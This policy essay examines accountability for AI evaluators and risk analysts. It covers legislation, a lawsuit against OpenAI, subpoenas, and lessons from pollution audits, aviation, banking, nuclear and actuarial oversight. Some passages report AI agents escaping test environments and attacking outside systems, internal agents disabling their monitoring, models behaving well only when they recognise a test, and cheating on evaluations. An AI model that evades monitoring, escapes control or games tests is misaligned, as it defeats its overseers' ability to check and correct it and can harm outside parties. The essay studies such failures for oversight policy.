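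AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Kalkar and colleagues report that auditors must register by 2029. The California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *AB 1405* (2025) describes an early version of the bill, which covered audits that state statute requires of companies. If the final law has the same scope, it may not affect frontier developers' assessors much at first, because SB 53 doesn't require an audit.

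Other governments are trying similar schemes. Kalkar and colleagues note that Connecticut set up a pilot in May 2026 that lets the state select up to five verification organisations. In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would require large developers to be assessed every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce. Assessments at that interval would fit the pace of releases better than an annual audit.

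### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred term for AI). As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, the two-page document asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of oversight:

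1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes any problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other layers, receives their reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

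The second layer would change the position of in-house staff the most. Under the accord, the board committee should receive the internal team's findings as well as briefings from executives. If a company followed this properly, its chief executive would find it harder to suppress a report that the monitoring system doesn't work.

The team's job is to check controls, though, which is narrower than checking the advice behind a release. An evaluator who discovered that staff were ignoring alerts could take the problem to the team, but an analyst who thought the company had accepted too much risk might have no obvious place to go, because the controls could all be working as intended. The coverage of the accord also doesn't mention any protection for team members if executives dislike their findings.

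The accord is voluntary and carries no legal penalties. Business Standard reports that it doesn't set up a common government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method, so each company can apparently choose its own auditor. Neither Business Standard nor Mascellino describes any duty to publish what the internal team, the auditor or the board committee finds, so a company could carry out all four layers without telling the public the results.

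Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. For now, the companies write the standards, hire the auditors and decide when a problem has been fixed.

OpenAI also has a binding commitment to California. When Attorney General Rob Bonta cleared its restructuring in 2025, the company signed an agreement that included an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which is based on reporting by POLITICO. The agreement applies to only one company, but it covers a step in the release process.

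### Do the rules reach individuals?

The penalties in the three state laws fall on developers. If an employee writes a careless risk assessment, the company may pay a fine, and it decides what happens to the employee. Consultants are even further removed from these penalties, because the state laws put no duties on firms that advise developers, except the auditor under the Illinois law.

A few provisions apply to individuals. Illinois requires the lead auditor to sign the audit and certify its results, which is the only personal certification in these laws. New York and Illinois require developers to name a point of contact, but that person only has to receive official inquiries. SB 813 defines an auditor to include a single person, so a consultant who works alone could in principle apply for designation, and then lose it for misconduct. The state whistleblower rules protect individual employees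 but don't require them to speak up.

Employees of AI developers do not have to certify that a risk assessment is honest or complete. The state laws also don't require in-house evaluators to have any qualifications. The European code sets expectations about qualifications and independence, but the developer that signed the code has to meet them, so an unqualified evaluator would not personally break any rule.

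New York's act preserves a developer's right to argue in court that someone else was responsible for a harm. A developer could perhaps use this argument against a consultant whose advice it had followed. That would be an odd kind of accountability, because the consultant would not have to answer for the advice until blaming them helped the developer.

There is a reasonable case for penalizing companies rather than individual evaluators, because companies have the money and control the tests and deadlines, and an evaluator who feared a personal fine might refuse the job or write reports too cautious to be useful. But this works only if the company has a strong reason to care about the quality of its analysis, and a $1 million penalty doesn't give it that reason.

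### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The first big attempt at enforcement relies mostly on older law. On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint's two claims are that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and that its conduct is a public nuisance. No court has ruled on either claim.

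The state alleges that about 700 autonomous agents took part in the attack, which lasted around two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI told the public its experimental testing was under strict controls and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. Bonta's office said the company chose to test dangerous models in "a flawed and exploitable testing environment", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

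The case centres on the evaluators' own work. California is now arguing that careless testing can itself be dangerous, and that a company can be liable for how it runs an evaluation even if it never releases the model. The laws on catastrophic risk, by contrast, mostly treat testing as a way to find danger.

Bonta described the break-in as one of 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK points out that these were cases in which OpenAI reported losing control of agents during testing, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. In the complaint, the state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation. If a court counted 80 violations against both named companies, the penalties would total only $400,000, though courts can count violations in other ways. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It is also asking for a court order forcing the company to change how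 it works, which could matter far more than the penalties.

The attorney general also complains about how OpenAI answered his questions. His office opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena around the end of that month. He said in the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that he was asking for more information on cybersecurity incidents and risks. The complaint alleges that OpenAI replied with "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders. The Vanguard USA (2026) takes this wording from a CyberScoop report.

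OpenAI denies that it has been secretive. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the company's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" since July to understand the problem. He said that the lawsuit appeared to single OpenAI out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified, and that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to. OpenAI has published a technical report and an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards.

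The reported statement doesn't deal specifically with the subpoena. OpenAI could have published a great deal and still given the state few internal documents, so both accounts may be accurate. Outsiders can't judge whether the answers were inadequate without seeing them, the questions and any objections the company's lawyers raised.

Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's disclosures. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta cited the company's report that its internal agents had been able to disable monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. The state is entitled to use public statements, but other developers may conclude that publishing less is safer. Laws that require disclosure reduce this problem because companies then can't avoid the risk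 by staying silent.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer-protection agency, is also investigating Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations. It confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed both companies, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The commission reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

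An investigation doesn't show that either company did anything wrong. But a demand for testimony places an obligation on individuals that the AI laws don't. An executive under oath has to answer personally, whereas a system card can attribute judgments to an unnamed "we".

The commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices may also give voluntary promises some force. If a company falsely tells customers that an independent auditor checks its controls, the commission could call that deceptive, even though the White House accord has no penalties of its own.

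### How investigators get unpublished assessments

An American attorney general who suspects a breach of consumer-protection law can usually demand documents before filing a lawsuit. In August, the Alabama Attorney General's Office sent OpenAI a far-reaching demand of this kind, *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), over the Hugging Face break-in.

Alabama asked OpenAI to identify every employee, officer and agent who had raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing, and to hand over all documents about those concerns. It also asked for all materials on the policies and oversight meant to keep evaluations safe, including any concerns that these were lacking. OpenAI had to provide drafts and annotated copies as well as final versions. The demand covered anything in the company's possession, no matter who had prepared it, so a consultant's report would count.

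Developers leave this kind of material out of their risk reports. An investigator could use the drafts to check whether a claim had changed from "may" to "does not", and the complaints to check whether executives had overruled a warning. The request for names is harder to defend. An evaluator who objected privately might not want to be on a list that their employer compiles for a government, and some people may keep quiet next time to avoid it. Alabama could have asked for the complaints first, and for names only where it needed a witness.

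The company can withhold some documents, mainly confidential legal advice and material its lawyers prepared for litigation. Alabama required a log listing each withheld document's date, author, recipients and subject, and the reason for withholding it. This makes it harder to hide awkward discussions by copying a lawyer into them. In American law, attorney-client privilege covers communications made to get legal advice, but not the underlying facts, so emailing a test result to the legal department doesn't make the result secret.

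The subpoena also forbade OpenAI to destroy relevant documents. If any had already been destroyed, OpenAI had to explain who destroyed them, when and why. Whoever compiled the response had to provide an affidavit of compliance, vouching for the search through the files. The subpoena did not require anyone to vouch for the risk assessments in those files.

A subpoena doesn't guarantee answers, as California's complaint suggests. A company can object that a request is too broad or send very little, and the state then has to ask a court to enforce the subpoena. Once there is a lawsuit, each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can punish a party that refuses. Both in-house evaluators and consultants could have to testify about what they advised, even though no AI law required them to sign anything.

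The public may still see little of what the state obtains. States usually keep investigative files confidential, and judges often bar the other side in a lawsuit from passing on a company's trade secrets. Documents generally become public when a party uses them in a hearing or at trial, unless the judge agrees to seal them. If California and OpenAI settled before then, the state's lawyers might have read the internal assessments of the July tests, but the public would still have only the company's published account.

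## What has worked in other industries?

A company's internal assessments are usually subpoenaed only after something has gone wrong. Regulators of factories, aircraft, banks, nuclear plants and pensions have tried to get honest assessments earlier, often from people the company employs or pays. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial of pollution auditors in India.

### Changing who pays the auditor

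Since 1996, the most polluting industrial plants in the state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. The plant hires and pays the auditor, and the report goes to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which can fine or close the plant. The safeguards were strict on paper. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification.

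Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the system still worked badly. Auditors and people at the plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. At the lower price, some auditors were probably inventing readings.

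The researchers and the board ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants. About half of them kept the old system. For the rest, four things changed:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges turned up unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
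4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, perhaps because a very low reading would have looked suspicious. The new system cut false reports by 80%, to about 6% of audits. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the improvement held when the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems, so the new rules apparently made the same auditors more honest.

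The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk from an accurate report because the board kept its harshest penalties for large violations.

The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If nobody checks the readings, a plant can still bribe a better-paid auditor, and back-checks are a weak deterrent if auditors can still win business by being lenient. Higher pay alone probably doesn't explain the results. The researchers estimate that doing the work properly added 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while the new system raised average pay by only 21,000. Without checks, an auditor would have earned more by taking the fee and making up the readings.

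The board formally approved changes to its audit scheme in 2012. A January 2015 revision included random assignment, fixed fees and rechecking, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. 3ie, which funded the study, gives no results for the revised scheme, so it's unclear whether the gains lasted outside the trial.

This evidence is most relevant to arrangements like Anthropic's with Accenture, where the developer chooses and pays its assessor. Even METR needs developers to invite it back, which gives them a kind of power over it that random assignment took away from the plants in Gujarat. Auditors also lied routinely under Gujarat's original rules, which required certification and rotation, and that is a reason not to rely on those two safeguards.

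Back-checks would be harder to copy. The sulphur dioxide in a chimney has a true concentration that a second engineer can measure. A second AI evaluator can rerun a test on the same model or recount a survey, which would catch mistakes like the missing answer that Anthropic counted as a no. But METR's three very different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol all came from the same test, and repeating the test wouldn't show which way of scoring it was right. Kalkar and colleagues describe the methods for evaluating AI as still maturing. If a funder paid assessors for agreeing with a back-check on questions like this, the assessors would have a reason to guess what the checker thinks.

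Plant operators also knew in advance when their auditor was coming, so they could run their filters harder that day. A similar problem arises when a model recognises a test and behaves well during it, but an unannounced visit to the developer's offices won't solve that problem.

Random assignment also needs enough assessors to choose from. In the first year of the trial, 42 audit firms were working in the sample. If only four organisations could assess an AI developer, the developer would have a one in four chance of drawing the same one the next year, and each assessor would expect to be back before long. Brundage and colleagues want terms of engagement that stop developers from shopping for favourable auditors, but they also count the shortage of auditors among the most urgent problems.

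### Boeing's engineers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets some of a manufacturer's employees approve designs and tests on its behalf. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees had this authority while the 737 MAX was in development, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. The FAA used to appoint such engineers individually, and they reported to it directly. Under a system that Boeing adopted in 2009, the company selected them and they reported to its managers.

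Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Each time, an automatic system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would respond within about four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote in its final report in 2020 that some of the engineers with delegated authority knew about this test, and it found no evidence that they had told the FAA.

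The committee also obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the delegated employees who responded, 39% perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% were worried about what would happen if they reported it.

That doesn't prove that pressure caused the flaw in MCAS. Poor communication was much of the problem. Boeing made the system considerably more powerful after first describing it to the FAA, and key FAA officials didn't know. The committee also found cases in which FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists. An employee who takes a concern to the regulator needs someone there who is willing to act on it.

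Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act lets the FAA fine supervisors at makers of large passenger aircraft who interfere with a delegated employee's work. Interference includes harassment, threats, and assigning duties that conflict with the delegated work. Neither the manufacturer nor the FAA may forbid the employee to talk to FAA staff. The FAA must approve each new appointment and assign its own advisers to the employees.

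The results so far are modest. In 2021, after the act passed, the FAA surveyed 32 of Boeing's delegated employees, and about a third described pressure or other obstacles to being open with the agency. In February 2024 an expert panel that the act had created reported that Boeing's new reporting lines left fewer opportunities for retaliation. But it found that managers could still punish people through their salaries and their ranking for furloughs. (A panel had blown off a 737 MAX in flight the month before, because of missing bolts. That was mainly a failure in manufacturing, so it says little about delegated certification.)

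The rule on direct contact would be simple to apply at an AI developer, though OpenAI's restrictions on who can talk to Apollo are nearly the opposite. A ban on interference would also have made the legal question in the dispute over Tomek Korbak's dismissal clearer, if his contact with METR had counted as protected work.

But Boeing's engineers were applying the FAA's standards. An engineer who thinks a design fails can cite the regulation, and the aircraft can't carry passengers without a certificate. American law requires no such certificate for an AI model, and developers set most of the safety thresholds themselves. An in-house evaluator could owe a duty to the government only if some agency had its own standards and enough skilled staff to respond to evaluators. The FAA struggled with this in an industry it had regulated for decades.

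### Living with the inspectors

Anthropic compared METR's access to that of the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks to catch risks before they reach the public, Infobae reported. Anthropic also acknowledged that the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic.

Charnock and colleagues cite the legal basis for this kind of access in banking and nuclear power. The banking statute lets examiners look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The nuclear rule requires a power plant's operator to give inspectors office space and immediate access equivalent to a regular employee's, subject to ordinary safety and security checks. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is on the way.

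Regulators have also tried to stop inspectors from growing too close to the companies they oversee. A resident nuclear inspector can normally stay at one site for no more than seven years. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, rotates the lead examiners at large banks. Senior examiners must generally wait a year before they can work for a bank they have supervised.

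| | Examiners at large national banks | Resident nuclear inspectors | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of access | Federal statute | Federal regulation | Anthropic's agreement |
| Who chooses them | The regulator | The regulator | METR picks its staff, but Anthropic chose METR |
| Who pays | The regulator, from fees that banks must pay | The regulator, largely from fees that operators must pay | METR's donors |
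| What they can see | All the bank's affairs | The plant, with access like an employee's | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see, with three excluded categories |
| Power to compel answers | Yes, under oath | The regulator can issue subpoenas | None |
| Power to stop something dangerous | The regulator can restrict or close the business | The regulator can order a shutdown | None |
| Limits on long stays | Rotation of lead examiners | Normally seven years at a site | Not reported |
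| What the public can read | Formal orders, but not examination reports | Most inspection reports | METR's reports, with any redactions |

Anthropic's comparison with bank supervision works best for access but fails on power. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law specialist and dean of law at the University of Wyoming, said that bank supervisors can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth or replace its managers. Evaluators under Anthropic's proposal could only investigate and report, and Hill wasn't sure what the point of them would be without such powers. She thought they would look a lot like an internal compliance department if a developer could pick them, control what they see and ignore their conclusions. Her remarks appear in the Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管* (2026), which summarises a CNBC report.

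Evaluators have some influence even without a veto. Albert Ziegler, who leads AI work at the security firm XBOW and has tested unreleased models, told the same outlet that evaluators can record risks that the developer missed and force it to make an informed decision. That is useful, but an AI developer can decline to invite evaluators back after an awkward finding, which a bank can't do with its examiners.

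Bank examiners also don't negotiate over what they may report to their superiors. By contrast, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, says that some contracts between AI developers and evaluators bar publication of confidential information without the developer's consent. Developers and evaluators have also discussed having the developer's staff watch embedded teams at work. This would protect trade secrets, but it would probably make employees more careful about what they told the evaluators.

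METR does better than bank examiners at publishing its findings. Examination reports on banks are confidential, and banks may not disclose them without permission. The secrecy is supposed to encourage candour and prevent bank runs, but it also prevents depositors from seeing an examiner's warning.

Jacob Krell's criticism that six people can't cover a whole laboratory is probably right, but bank examiners have been spread more thinly. The Comptroller's office had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when the bank had around 260,000 employees, or one examiner for every 4,000. Anthropic would need 24,000 employees for METR's six people to be spread as thinly. Headcount is a crude measure, though, because the examiners had established rules to check against and METR has to design many of its own tests.

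Those 65 examiners also missed one of the bank's biggest problems. In 2012 traders in JPMorgan's London office lost about $6.2 billion on a portfolio of credit derivatives. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left important information about the portfolio out of its regular reports, and that the examiners, despite working inside the bank, didn't grasp the danger until the press had written about it.

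Supervisors saw many of Silicon Valley Bank's problems but acted too slowly. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses and had not done enough to make it fix the ones they found.

US nuclear regulators failed in two ways at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, by misjudging warning signs and by delaying a shutdown. In 2002 workers there found that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that inspectors had known about signs of leakage and corrosion but had not recognised how serious they were. A few months before the discovery,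 the regulator's staff had drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of 2001, but then let it run until February. The agency's inspector general concluded that they did so in large part to spare the owner the cost.

Resident inspection may still be useful despite these failures, because the disasters that inspectors prevent seldom become public. Hill acknowledges that bank supervisors have also failed to prevent major collapses, and that critics often accuse them of being too close to the banks. She adds that constant supervision is expensive, which can favour large companies over small competitors.

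METR can borrow the inspectors' practice of working on site. A resident inspector can notice that staff ignore an alarm or can follow up a strange remark at lunch, and neither requires a settled theory of AI risk. METR could also publish a list of problems that Anthropic has left unfixed, which Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors could not easily have done. But inspectors can check a bank against capital rules and a reactor against its technical specifications. Legal powers would make METR more like a bank examiner, but it would still lack an agreed limit to enforce.

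### The actuary's duty to report

An actuary estimates whether an insurer or pension scheme will have enough money to pay what it has promised. The job resembles a risk analyst's because both combine data with assumptions about the future. Several countries require insurers or pension schemes to appoint a named actuary, so that a particular person has to answer for the estimate.

In Britain, the trustees of most pension schemes that promise a set income must appoint an actuary. Under the Pensions Act 2004, the actuary must write to the Pensions Regulator when there is reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken a law on running the scheme and that the breach is likely to be materially significant to the regulator. This duty overrides confidentiality, except for legally privileged material. An actuary who neglects it without a reasonable excuse can face a civil penalty, so actuaries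 take a personal risk by staying silent as well as by speaking up.

Canada has a more detailed procedure for insurance companies. An appointed actuary who finds something that could seriously damage the company's finances must write to its chief executive and chief financial officer, with a copy to the directors. If the company doesn't take suitable action, the actuary must inform the federal regulator. An actuary who resigns or loses the appointment must send the directors and the regulator a written statement of the reasons, and a successor must ask for that statement before taking over. Nobody had to file a comparable statement when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026.

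A personal duty on the actuary didn't save Equitable Life, a British insurer that had guaranteed many customers a minimum pension rate and had set aside too little money when the guarantees became expensive. British law required Equitable to have an appointed actuary, and the regulators relied heavily on that person's judgement. But from 1991 to 1997 Roy Ranson was both Equitable's appointed actuary and its chief executive, so part of his job as actuary was to warn the management he led. The company closed to new customers in December 2000, after losing a court case over the guarantees, and around a million policyholders were affected.

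Lord Penrose, who led an official inquiry into the collapse, criticised the dual role, and the Parliamentary Ombudsman later faulted the regulators for allowing it. Britain abolished the appointed actuary role for insurers at the end of 2004 and made boards more clearly responsible for the valuations. The Canadian law bars a chief executive from also serving as the actuary without the regulator's permission.

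Ranson's position has a fairly close parallel at Anthropic, where two co-founders have served as Responsible Scaling Officer, although neither was chief executive.

The exit statement and the order of escalation could work at an AI developer now, because they depend on a record of who warned whom and what happened next, not on agreement about how dangerous a model is. A legal duty to report "material" danger would be harder to apply. Actuaries pass years of examinations, work from long records of deaths and investment returns, and can lose their right to practise if their professional body finds misconduct. AI risk analysts have no common qualification or professional body. Without a shared idea of what a competent analyst would have noticed, a court could hardly tell whether an analyst who stayed silent had acted unreasonably or had honestly disagreed about the danger. Nervous analysts might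 also report everything, and a small regulator would then have trouble finding the warnings that mattered.

### What accountability does to judgement

Changing the rules for evaluators won't help much if expecting scrutiny makes them worse at judging. The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments on this question in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). They found that telling people they will have to justify themselves can make them think harder, say what their audience wants to hear, or defend a view they already hold.

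Timing explains some of the difference. In one of Tetlock's experiments, people read the evidence in a murder case and judged whether the defendant was guilty. The evidence they read first normally influenced them too much, but not if they knew from the start that they would have to justify their verdict. People who learned this only after reading the evidence still showed the bias, apparently because they had already made up their minds.

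The effect of accountability also depends on the audience. Tetlock and his colleagues asked people for their views on political questions and told some of them that they would have to explain those views to a liberal or a conservative. People who hadn't yet stated a position tended to shift towards the listener's opinion, which took less thought than working out their own. When they didn't know the listener's opinion, they considered more sides of the question. People who had already stated a position mostly looked for reasons to justify it.

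Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking when people know about it before they form an opinion and don't know what their audience believes. The audience should also be well informed, care about accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and be more interested in how people reached their judgement than in the outcome. In experiments on failing investments, people who expected others to judge them on results were more inclined to keep putting money in than people who expected questions about their reasoning.

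An in-house risk analyst meets few of these conditions. The analyst usually knows that the executives hope to launch, and often knows the date. The wording of Anthropic's staff survey even revealed which answer the company expected. If an outside review begins after the company has announced its decision, the analyst already has a published position to defend. The experiments suggest that analysts would reason better if the reviewer got involved before the first draft and didn't reveal which answer it expected.

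This may not apply to AI developers, because many of the participants were students who spent about an hour on problems in which they had no stake. An analyst with equity and a career to protect might conform more, or might take the work more seriously because the stakes are real.

Accountability also had drawbacks in the laboratory. In another of Tetlock's experiments, people predicted students' grades from useful facts, such as hours of study, mixed with irrelevant ones. Those who had to justify their predictions paid more attention to all the facts, and the irrelevant ones distorted their predictions more. Writing a very long risk report may have some of the same effect.

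Lerner and Tetlock found that accountability helped mainly when people could do better just by paying more attention. It didn't help when the task required a method they had never learned. An evaluator who expects tough questions will probably check the transcripts more carefully for cheating, but won't learn how to score a model that cheats just by expecting those questions.

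## Which reforms would make the role accountable?

In the experiments, accountability improved people's judgement mostly when they knew in advance that someone well informed would question their reasoning. Few evaluators or risk analysts at AI developers can expect this. Six reforms would make such questioning more likely by changing who sees their advice, who can punish them for it and who has to reply to it.

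The table gives a best guess at what each reform would have changed in three events of 2026. METR found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, whose job had included dealing with METR. Apollo Research accepted terms under which OpenAI decides which employees Apollo can interview.

| Reform | Anthropic's unsupported conclusion | Korbak's dismissal | Apollo's approved interviews |
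|---|---|---|---|
| Published decision record | Outsiders could have criticised the staff survey in February | Little, unless he had objected to a particular release | Apollo could compare what staff say with the written advice |
| Reporting line to independent directors | Little | OpenAI would have had to show directors its evidence first | Staff might speak more freely, but OpenAI would still choose them |
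| Outside review with guaranteed access and publication | The review could have started before the decision, and Anthropic would have had to reply | He would have had clearer rules on what he could tell METR | Apollo could interview anyone relevant |
| Common fund | Nothing, since METR took no money from Anthropic | Nothing | Little, unless the scheme also settled disputes over access |
| Licensing or personal sign-off | Whoever signed would have had a reason to check the miscounted answer | A professional body might have judged his conduct | Apollo's lead assessor could refuse to sign |
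| Escalation to government | Little, since METR agreed that the risk was very low | A regulator could have demanded OpenAI's reasons | An agency could order interviews, if it had that power |

### A published decision record

Before each major deployment decision, the analyst would write down the options, the evidence and a recommendation, and colleagues could add objections. The executive would then record the decision and the reasons. The company would publish a short version of this record, including whether the executive had followed the advice.

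Recent proposals stop short of this. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see decision records, meeting notes and logs of escalated concerns, but the public would get only a summary of the audit. Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* supports one important part of the idea. It argues that test results should lead to an explicit recommendation, anywhere from not releasing a model to releasing it without limits. Developers often publish worrying results and release the model anyway, and when nothing bad happens, people learn to ignore the results. Leicht gives the example of OpenAI's o1. Opponents of regulation could say that testers had worried about o1 and been wrong, even if no tester had advised against releasing it. If recommendations were published, outsiders could check what the testers had advised.

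The main danger is that people would stop writing things down. An executive who expects the record to turn up in court may ask for advice by phone, and an analyst may soften the advice. Sharing documents with an assessor carries some of this risk too. Charnock and colleagues warn that a company may be legally compelled to disclose board minutes and incident reports once it has shared them, and they cite a case in which a US court made a company hand over a forensic report on a data breach.

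But subpoenas can already reach internal records, so publishing a summary adds less legal risk than it might seem. The summary could leave out drafts and the names of people who objected. Regulators could also count a missing record against a company. Brundage and colleagues recommend such an adverse inference when a company refuses an auditor access without good reason, as happens in financial auditing. A company with no record would then look worse than one whose record showed disagreement.

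If Anthropic had published the wording of its staff survey in February, readers could have made METR's most basic criticism that week, that even the most reassuring answer ruled out very little. They probably wouldn't have found the missing answer, because whoever compiled the record would have repeated the miscount.

Readers would also have to trust the company to publish an honest summary. Mowshowitz was pleasantly surprised by how many mistakes Anthropic admitted in its August risk report, but only on the assumption that the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it". Someone with no stake in the launch needs to compare the published summary with the original.

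### A reporting line to independent directors

A committee of independent directors could make the role accountable. Senior evaluators and analysts would report to it as well as to management, and the company could not dismiss or demote them without its approval. Professional standards for internal auditors similarly require the board to approve the removal of the head of internal audit.

Parts of this idea have had support for years. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking employers not to retaliate against people who raise safety concerns, according to Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter*. Charnock and colleagues want serious or unresolved findings to go to the board. More than 200 researchers, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter from outside evaluators that also asks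 for protection from retaliation, The Indian Express reported. None of these proposals, as reported, would give directors a say over dismissals, the part that would matter most to a worried employee.

The rule would still let companies dismiss someone who leaks their secrets. They will object that directors who meet a few times a year are badly placed to investigate, but management would have to show the committee its evidence and let the employee answer. In Korbak's case, OpenAI would have had to identify what information he had mishandled, who had received it and which policy this broke. The directors might well have approved the dismissal. Even then, the public would have known that someone other than his accusers had examined the evidence, and Korbak would have been told what he had done wrong.

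A hearing would not remove every reason employees have to stay silent. Mikita Balesni, who was dismissed with Korbak, said former colleagues feared the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni had also discussed his safety proposal with a board member before he lost his job, so access to a director evidently does not guarantee the director's protection.

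Directors are a weaker safeguard against bad analysis. They often depend on executives for briefings, and a director with no background in survey design probably wouldn't have spotted the flaws that METR found. Brundage and colleagues don't think internal audit departments are independent enough to provide credible assurance on their own.

### Outside review that the company can't withdraw

METR could examine Anthropic's argument only because Anthropic allowed it to. A guaranteed review would give assessors the right to see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

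Such reviews can vary widely in depth. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers know how confident to be in an auditor's conclusion. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Typically a few weeks with versions of one system, and some company documents | There were no glaring problems in what the auditor examined | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
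| 2, moderate | Months with one or more systems, decision records and staff from several departments | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release procedure, in the areas examined | Problems elsewhere in the company, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years, with full access to models and authority to examine anything | The conclusion is very likely true, and most concealment would have come to light | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
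| 4, very high | Continuous checks of hardware, records and facilities by several independent teams | The company is complying, even if it has been trying hard to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend at least a level 1 audit for all frontier AI and want the most advanced developers to reach level 2 soon. In January 2026 they thought level 2 could be ready by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in it. Levels 3 and 4 depend on technology that isn't ready, such as reliable ways to prove how a company has used its computing power. Level 4 might eventually be necessary to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

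The difference between the first two levels matters in practice. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters affected 133 million contractor chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A level 1 auditor who tested the public product would probably have found the filters working. A level 2 auditor, who compares a company's policies with its records, might have found the gap, but only if the sample had included contractors.

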